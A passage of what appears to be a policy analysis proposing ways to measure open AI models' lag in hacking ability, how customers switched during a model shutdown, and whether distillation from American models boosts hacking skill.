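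| How many serious attacks use AI | The number stays low after open models catch up | The number jumps once open models catch up |

General rankings don't measure the delay well, because a model may be three months behind at writing and a year behind at hacking. To measure it, testers would need to give each new open model the same unpublished hacking tasks and compare the delay before and after a change such as the November chip rule.

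The June shutdown created a natural experiment on whether customers who lose access to a model switch for good. Companies such as OpenRouter could compare which models customers used before Fable 5 went off on 12 June, during the shutdown, and after it returned on 1 July. If most of those who moved to Chinese models came back, the fear that restrictions permanently drive customers away would look exaggerated. A lasting ban may have different effects from a short interruption, so researchers should also compare similar companies in countries with and without access.

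To learn how much distillation matters, a university could get permission to train two copies of the same open model, one on answers from an American model and the other on the same number of answers written by people or by the open model itself. If the first copy became much better at hacking than the second, stopping distillers would be worth considerable inconvenience to honest customers. If the two copies ended up about equal, restricting chips would probably slow a rival more than restricting answers would.

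Attacks are the most important measure, but they are harder to count because victims often hide them and investigators may not know which model an attacker used. If open models matched Mythos and hospitals were hacked no more often than before, defenders' head start would have been long enough.
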